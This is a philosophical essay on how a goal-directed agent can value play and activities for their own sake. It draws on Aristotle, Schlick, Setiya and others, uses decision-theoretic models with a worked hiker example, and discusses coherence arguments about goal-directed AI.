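# Play and creation for their own sake: how a goal-directed agent can act without a further end

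## Instrumental action and why play is a puzzle

Play is activity that people and other animals take up willingly, though it takes time and energy and they have no evident need for the result. The young of many species play most, but human adults also play cards and climb rocks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines play loosely as "the willing pursuit of seemingly unnecessary costs in pursuit of idiosyncratic ends". Free creation is closely related to play, since someone who doodles in a margin or hums a new tune may have no use for the result. The Philosopher's *Science, Art and Play* (1935) groups play with art and scientific research because the necessities of life do not usually set their aims.

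Philosophers and scientists usually explain an action by what the agent does it for, but play is hard to explain this way. For much of the twentieth century, the prevailing view in psychology was that rewards and punishments from the environment account for all behaviour, yet rhesus monkeys explored puzzle boxes that earned them nothing. Some researchers then proposed a primary drive to explore, alongside hunger and thirst. This named the behaviour but left it puzzling, because hunger plainly helps an animal survive and it is much less clear that play does. The philosophical question is whether an agent with goals can act without any further end, and if so, how such action differs from ordinary useful behaviour.

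### Means, ends and final value

A system is goal-directed if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it selects actions for their expected contribution to some goal. People, dogs and chess programs all qualify, however they work internally. An instrumental action is one the agent chooses because it expects the action to bring about something else it wants. Something has final value for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake.

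Helping people in need may be good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs may be good because it pleases them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* presents the argument that such a chain must end in something with final value, whose goodness does not derive from anything else. Aristotle made a similar argument about desire in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*: if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain".

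The regress argument is weaker as psychology than it looks. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, allows that a person might value one thing for another, and that for a third, without the chain ever ending in something valued for its own sake. The chain might even loop, as it would for a farmer who values himself partly for tending the fields and values tending the fields partly for the food they give him. Someone whose desires all worked like that could exist, though they might be irrational. The regress does show that wanting something for its own sake is ordinary, and that an agent that makes sense to itself does it all the time.

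Tenen also distinguishes two ways one thing can be for the sake of another. It can help cause the other thing, as an oven helps produce a cake, or it can be part of it, as a cup of sugar is. A person can value the same thing in two ways at once. A cyclist may want a bicycle for winning races and also admire it for the lines that make it fast.

Many writers say "intrinsic" or "terminal" where this vocabulary uses "final". The word "intrinsic" can mislead. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) describes a proposal to separate intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has as an end. A game of chess may matter to someone for its own sake because the opponent is an old friend, and the friendship is not an internal property of the game. *Terminal vs instrumental*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, describes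 events as part of a web of causes and effects. An event or a stretch of history has its terminal value whatever happens afterwards, while its instrumental value depends on its future. A walk to the bakery is wasted if the bakery turns out to have burned down, but an afternoon's play is still worthwhile if the playground closes for good that evening.

### The standard model of a goal-directed agent

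Decision theorists and computer scientists have made the idea of acting for a goal precise. The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process, and an errand illustrates its parts. A woman at home wants a fresh loaf of bread.

A *state* is her situation so far as it matters to the errand: at home, halfway to the bakery, in possession of the loaf. An *action* is something she can do in a state; here she can walk or cycle. *Transition probabilities* give, for each state and action, the chance of each next state. Walking takes her halfway for certain, and a second stretch of walking takes her to the loaf. Cycling gets her the loaf in a single step four times out of five, and otherwise a puncture ends the errand. A *reward* is a number that the model attaches to each step: 10 for getting the loaf and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action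 in every state. Finally a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The best policy is the one with the highest *expected discounted reward*,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ that of the second, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, each possibility weighted by its probability.

With γ at 0.9, walking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cycling 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she walks. Make her less patient, with γ at 0.7, and walking falls to 7 while cycling stays at 8, so she takes the bicycle. In neither case does the walk count for anything in itself. It enters the sum only through the loaf, and she switches to the bicycle as soon as the arithmetic favours it. (A modeller could add a reward for the walking, which is one way to bring play into the model and has difficulties of its own.)

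A simpler model drops the sequence of steps and divides means from ends more strictly. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a decision system with a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and the probability of each outcome given each action. For example, a brother chooses whether to give his sister penicillin, and the outcomes are that she lives or dies. Under the procedure in *Expected Utility Maximization*, he assigns probabilities and utilities to the outcomes, then takes the action with the highest sum of utility times probability. Only the outcomes have utilities. Giving penicillin has an expected utility, which he calculates from theirs, and no worth apart from it. Utility and expected utility are separate types, like whole numbers and decimals in a programming language that never converts between them. An agent of this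 design cannot record that it likes doing something unless somebody adds that activity to the list of outcomes.

### The dilemma

Play is puzzling because it seems to be either a means to a goal or not really action. If an agent plays for a goal, its action contributes to that goal and so looks like a means. If it plays for no goal, it can't have selected the action for the sake of anything, and the action looks like mere movement, like a sneeze or a twitch.

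The charge that play is mere movement is the easier one to answer. A five-year-old girl climbs the ladder of a playground slide, slides down, runs round and climbs again. A sack of sand would also slide down, but it would not climb back up. If the girl's shoe catches, she frees it, and if there is a queue at the ladder, she tries to scramble up the chute. Like anyone pursuing a goal, she adjusts her actions to reach it. Players also look for goals when they lack them. In The Philosopher's essay, a dog rolls a stone to its owner's feet and begs with its eyes, "Put an aim before me; I have none and would like to have one."

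The girl has goals, and some of what she does is plainly instrumental, such as climbing the ladder to get to the top. But the whole activity would be a means only if acting for a goal always meant acting for a goal beyond the activity. Aristotle denied this in the opening lines of the *Ethics*, where he wrote that some ends are activities and others are products apart from the activities that produce them. A shipbuilder, for example, aims to produce a ship. Where there is no such product, the activity can itself be the end, and its parts contribute to it as sugar contributes to a cake. The push-off is part of the sliding, and the girl need not want it for anything that comes after the slide.

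This removes the contradiction but leaves a difficulty. The goal of the woman's errand is a state to reach, and once she reaches it, she is done. The girl on the slide reaches the bottom and goes straight back to the ladder. If she wanted to be at the bottom, she could have stayed there instead of climbing. A theory that treats goals as states to reach has trouble explaining her behavior, which raises the question of what sort of goal would explain it better.

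### What "for its own sake" denies

People who say that the girl slides for its own sake may be denying any of three things. They may mean that she has no further end in view, which is a claim about her *motive*, or what she acts for. They may mean that no useful effect explains why she behaves like this, which is a claim about *function*, the effect for which evolution, training or a designer gave her the motive. Or they may mean that no need forces her to slide, which is a claim about *necessity*.

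According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, any answer to why animals play other than "because it's fun" would seem to miss the point. That answer gives their motive, but the function of play remains in dispute. Necessity clearly makes a difference, because animals, including human children, are much less likely to play when they are hungry, stressed, sick or injured.

The girl on the slide has no further end and nothing compels her, but her taste for climbing and sliding may well have a function. Suppose that such play trains balance, and that children have the taste because it did so for their ancestors. She does not know this, and it is no part of what she is after. Or suppose the taste is a by-product. Dolphins blow bubble nets to catch fish, and on one account they go on blowing bubbles when there is no prey simply because they have the habit. If a liking for slides arose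 in that way, it would have no function, and her motive would be the same. A useful effect is not enough to make a function, either. Sliding may keep her warm on a cold day without that being why children like to slide.

Her brother is there because an aunt has promised him a sticker for ten turns. The sticker is a further end, but he doesn't need it. A third child has to be there because he is recovering from a broken leg and a physiotherapist has ordered him to climb. After two turns he has forgotten the leg and is sliding for the sake of sliding, even though he came to the playground out of need.

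People who confuse the motive for play with its function can argue without actually disagreeing. If one says that children play for fun and another says that they play to practise adult skills, both may be right, the first about motive and the second about function. This distinction does not settle the harder question of whether a function could still make play a means indirectly. But the puzzle of how an agent with goals can act without a further end is first a question about motive.

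### Aristotle and Schlick

Late in the *Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether a happy life could consist in amusement. He grants that we do not seem to choose amusements for the sake of other things, and that they can even harm us by leading us to neglect our health and property. He also grants that people in power spend their leisure on them, but he answers that power is no sign of virtue or good sense, and that children too think the things they prize among themselves are best. He thinks it would be strange to toil and suffer all one's life in order to amuse oneself. He instead approves of a maxim he credits to the sage Anacharsis, "to amuse oneself in order that one may exert oneself" (in the Ross translation). Amusement, he says, is a sort of relaxation, which we need because we cannot work without a break.

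Most of this bears on whether play deserves to be the goal of a life, not on whether players act for anything beyond the play. Someone who makes play their final end may choose badly but still has it as their final end. The claim about relaxation is more relevant to what players act for. It fits an office worker who plays patience for ten minutes in order to get back to a report. For the girl on the slide, it describes at best the function of her play, not her purpose. Aristotle's first book leaves room for a milder view. He says there that we choose honour, pleasure and reason for the sake of happiness, but also for themselves, and would choose them even if nothing resulted from them. Play could likewise be chosen both for itself and for rest.

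In his 1927 essay *On the Meaning of Life*, Moritz Schlick (1882–1936), a central figure in logical positivism, argued that a life spent only on work is circular (Pollard 2021, *Moritz Schlick on the value of play*, quotes the argument at length). We work in order to go on existing, but mere existence is worthless without some content, and what fills most of our days is work. The products of work mostly serve more work. To escape the circle, a life needs activities that carry their purpose within themselves, now commonly called autotelic activities. Schlick calls them play. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* summarises his view as holding that work is meaningful only if it can turn into play, something a person would do with delight even if nothing came of it.

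Schlick holds that play can be useful. An action counts as work, he writes, only when it proceeds from "the thought of its fruit", so a useful result does not by itself turn play into work. His example is the artist, whose activity is itself pleasure and who produces lasting values half by accident. Because he distinguishes an action's motive from its useful effects, he can say that ploughing, weaving and cobbling can all become play.

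Pollard thinks Schlick's quarrel with Aristotle is largely verbal. Aristotle uses "play" for rest between periods of work and "leisure" for activity that is its own end, which Schlick calls play. That seems right about the definitions, but Aristotle and Schlick still differ over which activities qualify. Aristotle ranks serious things above amusing ones and puts the activity of the better part of us highest, whereas Schlick is willing to include a cobbler's work.

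Schlick also thought that play originated in necessity. Vrahimis, in *Russell and Schlick on Work and Play*, traces this view to Schlick's 1909 book *Lebensweisheit*, which counted nearly everything that living things do as work. Even sensation was work, since an animal's senses help it survive by guiding it through its surroundings. To explain how evolution could still produce activity for its own sake, Schlick argued that work gradually adapts an animal to its environment until, at times, all its drives are satisfied. It can then do for enjoyment what it used to do from need, such as looking at something because the sight is pleasing.

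The finding that hungry animals play less fits this well, but it does not show that play is impossible while a need persists. Pollard gives a good counterexample, taken from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. Rico Medellin worked on an assembly line, repeating one operation almost six hundred times a day. Each unit was supposed to take him forty-three seconds. He treated the job as an athlete treats a race, worked out a private routine for his tools and movements, and after five years had cut his best daily average to twenty-eight seconds. He needed the wage, and he still enjoyed the work. Pollard concludes that he was playing, and that play is a state a person can reach in any activity.

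Pollard's supporting figures measure flow, Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete and enjoyable absorption. He had people carry pagers for a week and fill in a form whenever the pager went off. In one study with 4,800 responses, they reported flow as much as 54 per cent of the time at work but in only 18 per cent of responses during leisure. So absorption does not depend on free time. Pollard treats flow and play as the same thing, but the figures don't support this, because a person can be wholly absorbed in a task and still drop it when the pay stops.

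## Valuing an activity rather than its result

Someone who stops a task when the pay stops was working for the pay, however much the task absorbed them. If they carry on unpaid, they presumably have another reason, and the simplest is that they like doing it. This seems to be true of the girl on the slide. Her behaviour can be modelled as goal-directed because a modeller can attach value to an activity as easily as to the state it produces. Giving that value a number makes it possible to work out how an agent who wants the activity will choose differently from one who wants only the result.

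### Where to put the value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a formula for expected utility that weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. The formula does not specify what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the state in which the agent ends up, then its utility is an *outcome utility*, and two routes to the same state score the same, even if the agent dances along one and crawls along the other.

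A modeller might try to get the activity in by describing the outcome more fully, as "at the summit, having walked" instead of "at the summit". But this describes the same place with a different past. The past may have left a trace, such as muddy boots, but a hiker who only wanted to be at the top in muddy boots could take the cable car and look for a puddle. If she wants to have really walked, the score has to depend on the past itself. It is then a *history utility*, a score for the whole course of states and actions:

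U(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T),

where s₀ is the state she starts in, a₀ is her first action, and s_T is the state in which she finishes. An outcome utility is the special case in which only s_T makes any difference.

A reward on state-action pairs, r(s, a), lies between the two and depends on what the agent does in each state. The woman fetching her loaf earned a reward only for getting it, but a modeller could also reward her for each stretch of walking. Such a reward depends on only one step at a time, which is a limitation. Suppose a hiker dislikes retracing her steps. If the state records only where she is, a stretch of path must earn her the same reward on the tenth visit as on the first. The modeller can fix this by adding a list of the paths she has already used to the state. With enough memory in the state, rewards can express whatever a history utility can, but the states are then more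 or less histories.

### The walk to the summit

Suppose a hiker values being at the summit of a hill at 10 and staying at home at 0. Taking the cable car subtracts 1 for the fare, and walking subtracts 4 for the time and sore feet. If nothing else matters to her, the ride is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the walk 10 − 4 = 6, so she rides.

Now suppose she also values the walking itself, at w. An outcome utility could account for the money she has spent and how sore her feet are, since both are part of her state when she arrives, but w requires a history utility or a reward on the act of walking. The walk is now worth 6 + w to her, so she walks if 6 + w is more than 9, or w is more than 3.

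One morning the operator offers her a free ride. Riding is now worth the full 10 and walking is worth 10 + w − 4, so she turns the ride down only if w is above 4. The summit's value doesn't affect her choice because she gets there either way. On another morning, fog hides the view and the summit is worth nothing. Walking is then worth w − 4 and staying at home 0, so she sets out if w is above 4. In both cases, her choice depends only on whether the value of walking exceeds its cost.

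| Situation | w = 2 | w = 3.5 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride costs 1 | rides (9 against 8) | walks (9.5 against 9) | walks (12 against 9) |
| Ride is free | rides (10 against 8) | rides (10 against 9.5) | walks (12 against 10) |
| Summit worth nothing | stays at home (0 against −2) | stays at home (0 against −0.5) | walks (2 against 0) |

The free ride is an example of the *shortcut test*, in which we consider whether an agent would accept the result without the activity. If she wanted only the summit, she would have no reason to refuse. Aristotle used a different test, removing the result as the fog does, when he wrote that we would choose honour, pleasure and reason even if nothing resulted from them.

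Accepting the shortcut is weaker evidence about whether a hiker likes walking than refusing it. The hiker with w at 3.5 takes the free ride, although she likes walking enough to turn down a ride that costs 1. The hiker with w at 2 also likes walking but never walks. To detect a slight liking, the operator would have to make the ride as tiresome as the walk, perhaps by making the hiker stand in a queue. If the two are equally tiresome, she walks whenever w is above 0. He could also measure a strong liking by offering to pay her to ride. A hiker with w at 6 refuses until the payment exceeds 2.

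A refusal can also be misleading. Suppose that walking is worth nothing to her in itself but she values the exercise at 5. Her walk is worth 11 and the free ride 10, so she refuses the ride, even though she walks only for the results. A fair test has to offer her everything she expects to get from the walk, including fitness. Whether it should also offer her the pleasure she takes in walking is a separate and harder question.

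In the table, the free ride and the fog always lead to the same conclusion about whether the walk is worth the effort, but only because w stays fixed when the summit loses its value. In other cases, w may fall too. In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) argues that there would be no reason to compose music if nobody had any reason to perform it or listen to it, yet composing is not a mere means to listening. A composer might well refuse a finished score and still give up if nobody could ever hear music again. Similarly, suppose a hiker's w is 6 when the summit is worth 10 and 0 when it is worth nothing. She refuses the free ride but stays at home in the fog, because she values the walk for more than its result, but only as a walk to somewhere worth going. Setiya calls this kind of value derivative but not instrumental, and of the two tests, only the shortcut test can detect it.

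### Activities that are complete at every moment

Philosophers have long sorted activities by whether they aim at a finish. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle calls an activity that aims at a finish a movement (*kinesis*) and one that already contains its end an actuality (*energeia*). He tells them apart by the tenses of verbs. Someone who is seeing a thing has at the same time seen it, but someone who is learning a thing has not yet learnt it. Slimming has to stop once the fat has gone, whereas living well has no such stopping point.

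Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* has a longer example. Building a temple includes fitting stones together, fluting a column and carving a triglyph. These parts differ in kind from one another and from the whole, and the work is complete only when the temple stands. Seeing has no such parts and is complete at every moment.

The classicist Myles Burnyeat argues in *Kinēsis vs. energeia* that the passage in the *Metaphysics* does not fit the programme of the book around it, so it may not belong there. That is a reason not to rely on its exact wording, but the *Ethics* draws a similar contrast.

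Aristotle lists walking among the movements, along with building. In the *Ethics* he explains that a walk goes from one place to another and that the "whence and whither" give it its form, so walking half a racecourse is not the same walk as walking the whole. This seems to leave no room for someone who simply likes to walk. Setiya, following the scholar Aryeh Kosman, answers that Aristotle means walking from A to B. One can also go for a walk with no particular destination, and anyone doing that has already gone for a walk.

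Setiya borrows the words *telic* and *atelic* from linguistics. A telic activity "includes in its nature a terminal point", at which it is finished. Walking home and writing an essay are telic. An atelic activity, such as going for a walk, has no such point, so one can stop doing it but never complete it. In *Against Seizing the Day*, a reply to Setiya, Kauppinen mentions that linguists test for the difference by asking whether one can finish an activity or only stop it. By this test, the girl's slide down the chute is telic because she can finish it, while her playing on the chute is atelic because she can only stop.

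Whether an activity is telic or atelic depends on whether it aims at a finish, not on whether it ends or goes on. A man who walks home every evening is repeating a telic activity, and the repetition does not make it atelic. Setiya also counts as telic a project that nobody could finish, such as listing all the prime numbers, because whoever takes it up is still aiming at the end of the list. An observer who watches for a limited time may not be able to tell whether an activity aims at a finish.

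Setiya is interested in why a successful life can feel empty. Someone who cares most about projects spends each day trying to finish them, and so to remove them from their life, "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". He recommends reversing the order of reasons, so that one writes an essay in order to study Aristotle rather than studying Aristotle in order to write an essay. But he admits that doing philosophy always involves doing something that can be finished, such as reading a book or working through a problem. Likewise, the girl on the slide cannot slide without getting to the bottom.

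### Which distinction the model captures

The number w in the summit example could be the value of either kind of activity. Suppose the walk has four stretches, each worth −1 before w is counted, and w is 6 for each of two hikers. One values making the whole ascent on foot, so she gets all 6 at the top. The other values walking, so she gets 1.5 on each stretch. On an ordinary day they do the same things, and the whole walk is worth 12 to each of them.

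If a landslide closes the path after two stretches, both hikers have to give up. The hiker who wanted to make the ascent has spent 2 and gained nothing. The hiker who wanted to walk has also spent 2 but has gained 3, so she is 1 ahead. In Setiya's terms, the first values a telic activity and the second an atelic one, and the model shows how differently an interruption affects them.

Both of them would have refused the free ride, so the shortcut test doesn't distinguish them. It shouldn't, because whether an activity has final value doesn't depend on whether it has a point of completion. The hiker who wants to make the ascent values a telic activity for its own sake, and someone can take an aimless stroll purely to recover energy for work. Setiya agrees that telic ends can have value of their own, although he is tempted, "with some anxiety and much self-doubt", by the thought that in an ideal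 life we could treat them as mere means.

A reward for each step captures Aristotle's idea of completeness fairly well, since what the hiker gains from one stretch does not depend on whether she ever walks the next. But it can also keep her from ever reaching the summit. Suppose walking is worth 2.5 a stretch, so that she nets 1.5, the discount factor is 0.9, as it was for the patient woman on her errand, and the outing ends at the top. One stretch below the summit, going up is worth 1.5 + 10 = 11.5, while pacing up and down the same stretch forever is worth 1.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 15, so she never goes up. If walking were worth only 1.5 a stretch, she would net 0.5, endless pacing would be worth 5, and she would go up. Endless pacing would be strange in a hiker, but it is close to what the girl on the slide does.

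The numbers do not show why an agent values the activity, which is the subject of Kauppinen's main objections to Setiya. Some of these objections concern what makes a life meaningful. Kauppinen thinks that a life of aimless walks and time with friends would not merit pride or admiration, and that it would make no difference if someone weren't around tomorrow to keep paddleboarding. He may well be right, but someone can value a pastime as an end even if it doesn't give their life a point.

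Kauppinen also argues that someone who works on a philosophical problem for the sake of philosophising has to take the problem seriously, and cannot at the same time think that it does not matter whether they solve it. In terms of the summit example, they cannot set the value of the result to zero and expect w to stay the same. This seems right about solving problems, but much less plausible about a walk in the park, which one can enjoy with no interest in where the path leads. Activities that consist in pursuing a goal therefore need separate treatment.

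Kauppinen goes further, claiming that nobody has a reason to engage in an atelic activity unless they have a reason to engage in the telic activity it is an aspect of. The slide is a counterexample, or at least it shows that the reason for the telic activity can depend on the reason for the atelic one. The girl has a reason to get to the bottom only because getting there is part of sliding.

Kauppinen also draws a distinction that limits the shortcut test. A *strongly atelic* activity, such as a stroll, has no aim outside itself. A *weakly atelic* activity has no finish but serves a further value, such as friendship or good governance, which exists only in and through the activity and only while it lasts. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya lists walking, reading, parenting and time with friends together as atelic activities, but Kauppinen would put parenting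 in the weaker class. No one could offer a parent the value of bringing up a child without the parent raising the child. The shortcut test does not apply when the result cannot exist without the activity.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility

So far we have assumed that w is known. An observer who sees a hiker on the path doesn't know w and can always account for her walk by supposing that w is large, but a supposition that is always available doesn't explain anything.

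AI safety researchers have argued over a general form of this problem, which is whether an advanced AI system with coherent preferences would have to pursue goals. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, by Shah, describes the arguments behind the idea that it would. They are supposed to show that an agent who departs from expected utility theory follows a *dominated* strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. The standard illustration is a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap. After three swaps she has what she started with and less money.

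The girl on the slide seems to be a similar case. Suppose the effort of each climb lowers her utility by 1. After every lap she is back at the foot of the ladder and a little more tired, so if only her position counts, she would have done better to stand still. But if each slide raises her utility by 3, she gains 2 a lap. Whether she is wasting her effort depends on whether her utility is defined over states or over histories.

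Defining utility over whole histories lets a modeller describe her as a utility maximiser, but it works for any system, even a robot that only twitches. The modeller can assign 1 to every history in which the system always does what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other history. The system's behaviour then maximises this utility. (If the modeller instead rewards each step, the robot might gain by deviating once to avoid an early end and then collecting rewards for longer. Setting all rewards to zero after the first deviation prevents this.) AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, because an agent could have a utility function that ranks whatever it did above everything else. The same method lets a modeller redescribe an agent that chooses its own goals as one with a single fixed goal,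 which is a separate problem.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by Ronny Fernandez, summarises Shah's argument. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not show that a system is goal-directed. Fernandez accepts the argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important link between goals and coherence as defined by von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for preferences among gambles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah. She defines a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The girl on the slide fits that definition as long as outcomes can include a spell of sliding and not only end states.

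Others dispute what the theorems prove. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay, denies that any theorem proves the claim people in this debate often cite, that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, however, johnswentworth (2024) offers a theorem for a small, fully specified case, where each state and action determine the next state with certainty and value attaches only to the state at some final time. Valuing only the final state gives the result some content, but it leaves out play. Under that assumption, two hikers who finish in the same state have done equally well, however they got there, and a hiker who gave up money for the sake of the walk has gained nothing in return.

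The outcome of this dispute matters little for the question about play. If no such theorem exists, none can show that the player is incoherent. If some do exist, they apply only after somebody has decided what counts as an outcome and what counts as a wasted resource, and a player can object to that decision. Climbing the ladder wastes effort if the aim is to be at the bottom, but it is part of the game for someone who wants to slide. So coherence doesn't rule out play, but it doesn't help to identify play either, since the twitching robot meets the standard as easily as the girl does.

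### What the agent would have done

A natural reply is that we should consider what a system would have done in other circumstances as well as what it did. If an observer learns that the hiker would also refuse a free ride and would set out even in fog, "she likes walking" does more than label one morning's walk.

This is good advice, but counterfactual choices alone do not defeat the trick. A policy already specifies what an agent would do in every situation, and a history can include a free ride. The utility function that gives 1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else therefore fits all of the hiker's hypothetical choices as well as her actual ones.

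The trick fails only if there is a limit on what the utility may depend on. In the summit example, the value of walking, w, is a single number that stays the same from one morning to the next. An observer who sees the hiker refuse the free ride can infer that w is above 4 and predict that she will set out in the fog. If she stays at home, the prediction was wrong and the observer has to revise the model, perhaps by treating her like the composer. The function that copies her policy can never be wrong in this way, because nobody can write it down until they know what she would do. It is also far larger than the simple model. For twenty choices between two options, it has to single out the right one of 1,048,576 courses of action, while the simple model needs one number.

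Suppose that at the foot of the hill the path is on the left and the cable car is on the right. A man who always turns left will walk when the ride costs 1, when it is free, and when there is fog, just like the hiker with w at 6. If the operator swaps the path and the cable car, the hiker still takes the path, but the man takes the cable car. Counterfactual choices are informative when only one feature of the situation changes, because they then show which feature the choice depended on.

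A defender of the triviality objection could answer that the man values turning left, and perhaps he does. If he would climb a fence or pay a toll to turn left, then turning left is a goal of his, however odd, and an observer who assumes this goal will predict his behavior well. But if he turns left only when nothing is in the way, assuming the goal adds nothing to a description of his habit. By this test, the girl valued sliding, because she freed her shoe and tried to scramble up the chute.

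Even many tests may not show whether someone values an activity or one of its effects, if the two always occur together. A hiker who gets exercise whenever she walks might refuse every free cable car ride because she wants to walk or because she wants the exercise. To find out which, an observer needs a case that separates the two, such as a gym where she could get the same exercise that morning. If she would give up the hills for the gym, she was walking for her fitness.

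## Whether the player is really after pleasure

A person can get exercise at a gym without going for a walk, but it is harder to separate walking from the pleasure of walking. If asked why she keeps sliding, the girl on the slide will probably say that it's fun. If fun is what she wants, sliding seems to be her way of getting it, so she has a further end after all. Almost any willing player could give the same answer. In the summit example, w, which was supposed to be the value of walking, would then be the value of a feeling that the walk produces.

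The objection assumes that pleasure is separate from the activity that produces it, as a loaf is separate from baking. That assumption is disputable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question whether pleasure is "an isolable experience" at all.

### Schmid's case against autotelic play

The philosopher Stephen Schmid makes the objection as part of a wider attack on the idea that play is autotelic. Johan Huizinga, who wrote the classic study *Homo Ludens*, held that play has its aim in itself, and Bernard Suits, a philosopher of games, made this a necessary condition of play. According to Schmid, philosophers of sport use "autotelic" in three ways, which Klein sets out in *The Value of Play and the Good Human Life*.

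On the *metaphysical account*, an activity has some property that makes it an end in itself. Schmid objects that there is no obvious way to identify this property. A pitcher throws a baseball to strike out a batter, but someone else may throw one just to throw it, so the property can't belong to throwing as such. On the *intrinsically valued account*, the player values the activity for its own sake. Schmid thinks this is either circular, because it says the activity is intrinsically valuable because it is intrinsically valuable, or moves the value from the activity to a state of mind such as enjoyment. On the *intrinsic reasons account*, people play for reasons such as fun or challenge. Schmid accepts this account but thinks it works just as well without the word "autotelic".

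Schmid also thinks the word "autotelic" leads to an absurd result. If players must have no further purpose, and fun is a further purpose, hardly anyone has ever played. Philosophers could reply that some activities are more autotelic than others, but Schmid prefers to define play by intrinsic reasons alone. He grounds these reasons in psychological needs, such as the need for autonomy, and thinks we can identify them by studying how different reasons affect behaviour.

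Schmid is probably right that "autotelic" is a poor definition of play. In *Games and the Good Life*, Ridge (2021) discusses Suits's example of a soldier who contemplates God for its own sake when he should be defending his city. Suits counts this as play, but Ridge thinks it is far too serious. Ridge also cites a study by Smith and Vollstedt, who found that intrinsic motivation had a negligible effect on ordinary people's judgments of what counts as play. But many players may still act without a further end.

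A need for autonomy might explain why people enjoy games, just as a need for food explains why they enjoy eating. But even if play has the function of meeting that need, a player may not be playing in order to meet it.

In *Play as an Autotelic Activity*, Reimer (2024) defends the word "autotelic" against Schmid. He argues that calling an activity an end in itself means that someone's reasoning stops there, not that the activity has a special property. Throwing as a type of action is neither a means nor an end, but a particular throw is one or the other, depending on the thrower's intention. This also answers the charge of circularity, because to say where someone's reasoning stops is not to explain why the activity is valuable.

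### Means and ends inside an activity

Players constantly do one thing as a means to another, and Reimer begins by explaining how they can still be playing for its own sake. A man who bakes a cake for a birthday party breaks the eggs to make the batter and makes the batter to get a cake. If he could skip the baking and still have a cake to serve, he would. Another man bakes because he likes baking. He follows the same steps and is also trying to make a cake, but he doesn't want to skip any of them. He stirs only as long as the batter needs, because he isn't baking for the sake of stirring either. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai called such an activity *orthotelic*, meaning that the whole is an end in itself while its parts are means to a goal within it.

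The goal within a game is to win. If a player enters a tournament only for the prize money and loses, she has wasted the day, but a player who entered for the sake of the game may be disappointed and still think the match was worth playing.

None of this answers the objection about pleasure. The second man doesn't bake for a party, but he might bake for enjoyment, which would also be an end beyond the baking.

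### Acting from pleasure

To show that he need not, Reimer draws on the philosopher Candace Vogler (2009), who distinguishes between acting from pleasure and reasoning about means in *Reasonably Vicious*. Some pleasures are clearly products of an action. People take the drug MDMA for the euphoria, and anyone who dislikes swallowing pills would gladly have the euphoria without the pill. But someone who plays tennis from pleasure enjoys being absorbed in the game, and she has that pleasure only while she gives the game her full attention. It is neither a reward that arrives after the match nor a sensation that merely accompanies the strokes. Reimer quotes Gilbert Ryle on a man who enjoys digging: "His digging was his pleasure, and not a vehicle of his pleasure."

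Reimer adds that anyone who treats each move in a basketball match as a way of producing pleasure will probably not enjoy it. This is true, but what players attend to during a match does not settle why they chose to play. People who try hard to fall asleep tend to stay awake, yet they go to bed in order to sleep. Likewise, a woman could book a tennis court in order to enjoy herself and forget about enjoying herself once the match begins.

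The better argument is that the player's pleasure cannot be separated from the game. If enjoying tennis is just playing it in a certain absorbed way, her pleasure is not a separate product she could aim at. Pleasure might also be inseparable from the activity even if it is something extra. Price (2017) reads Aristotle as holding that a sense in good condition, directed at a good object, guarantees pleasure, although the pleasure is something added.

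This account does not have to fit every pleasure. In *Play as an Autotelic Activity*, a conference talk on the same argument, Reimer (2025) claims only that people can do at least some things both from pleasure and for their own sake. That is enough to show that someone who plays "because it's fun" need not be using play as a means to fun.

### Productive means and constituent parts

People can also do something for fun in the sense that doing it is part of the fun. An oven is a *productive means* to a cake because it helps to cause a separate result, while the sugar is a *constituent part* of the cake. In Klein's example, swinging a bat is part of playing baseball, not a cause of the game taking place. The same swing is also a productive means to hitting the ball, so an action can be part of one thing and a means to another.

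A family might go to the beach to have fun, and their fun consists of swimming and digging in the sand. They dig for fun, but the fun isn't a separate result of the digging. If they had spent the day in bed with equally pleasant sensations, they would not have had the day they wanted.

Klein uses this distinction to argue that play is neither autotelic nor instrumental. His model is Aristotle's account of virtue and friendship. A brave person does brave things for their own sake, but acting bravely is also part of living well. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, explains that this is consistent because *eudaimonia*, the best possible life, is made up of activities that are ends in themselves. People can therefore pursue those activities both for themselves and for the sake of such a life. *Eudaimonia* is "a life, not the reward of a life". Klein gives the example of his friend Joe.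 Friends are good for one's mental health, but that isn't mainly why he is friends with Joe. They enjoy each other's company and care about each other. He considers friendship as part of a good life only when he thinks about how people should live.

Klein argues that play belongs in a good life because it shares some of a good life's main features. A good life is self-directed, and people can experience self-direction more immediately in a short game than in a decades-long career. A good life also suits the person living it, and different games suit different people. Klein likes Sudoku, for example, which others hate. Finally, a good life involves other people, and many games do too.

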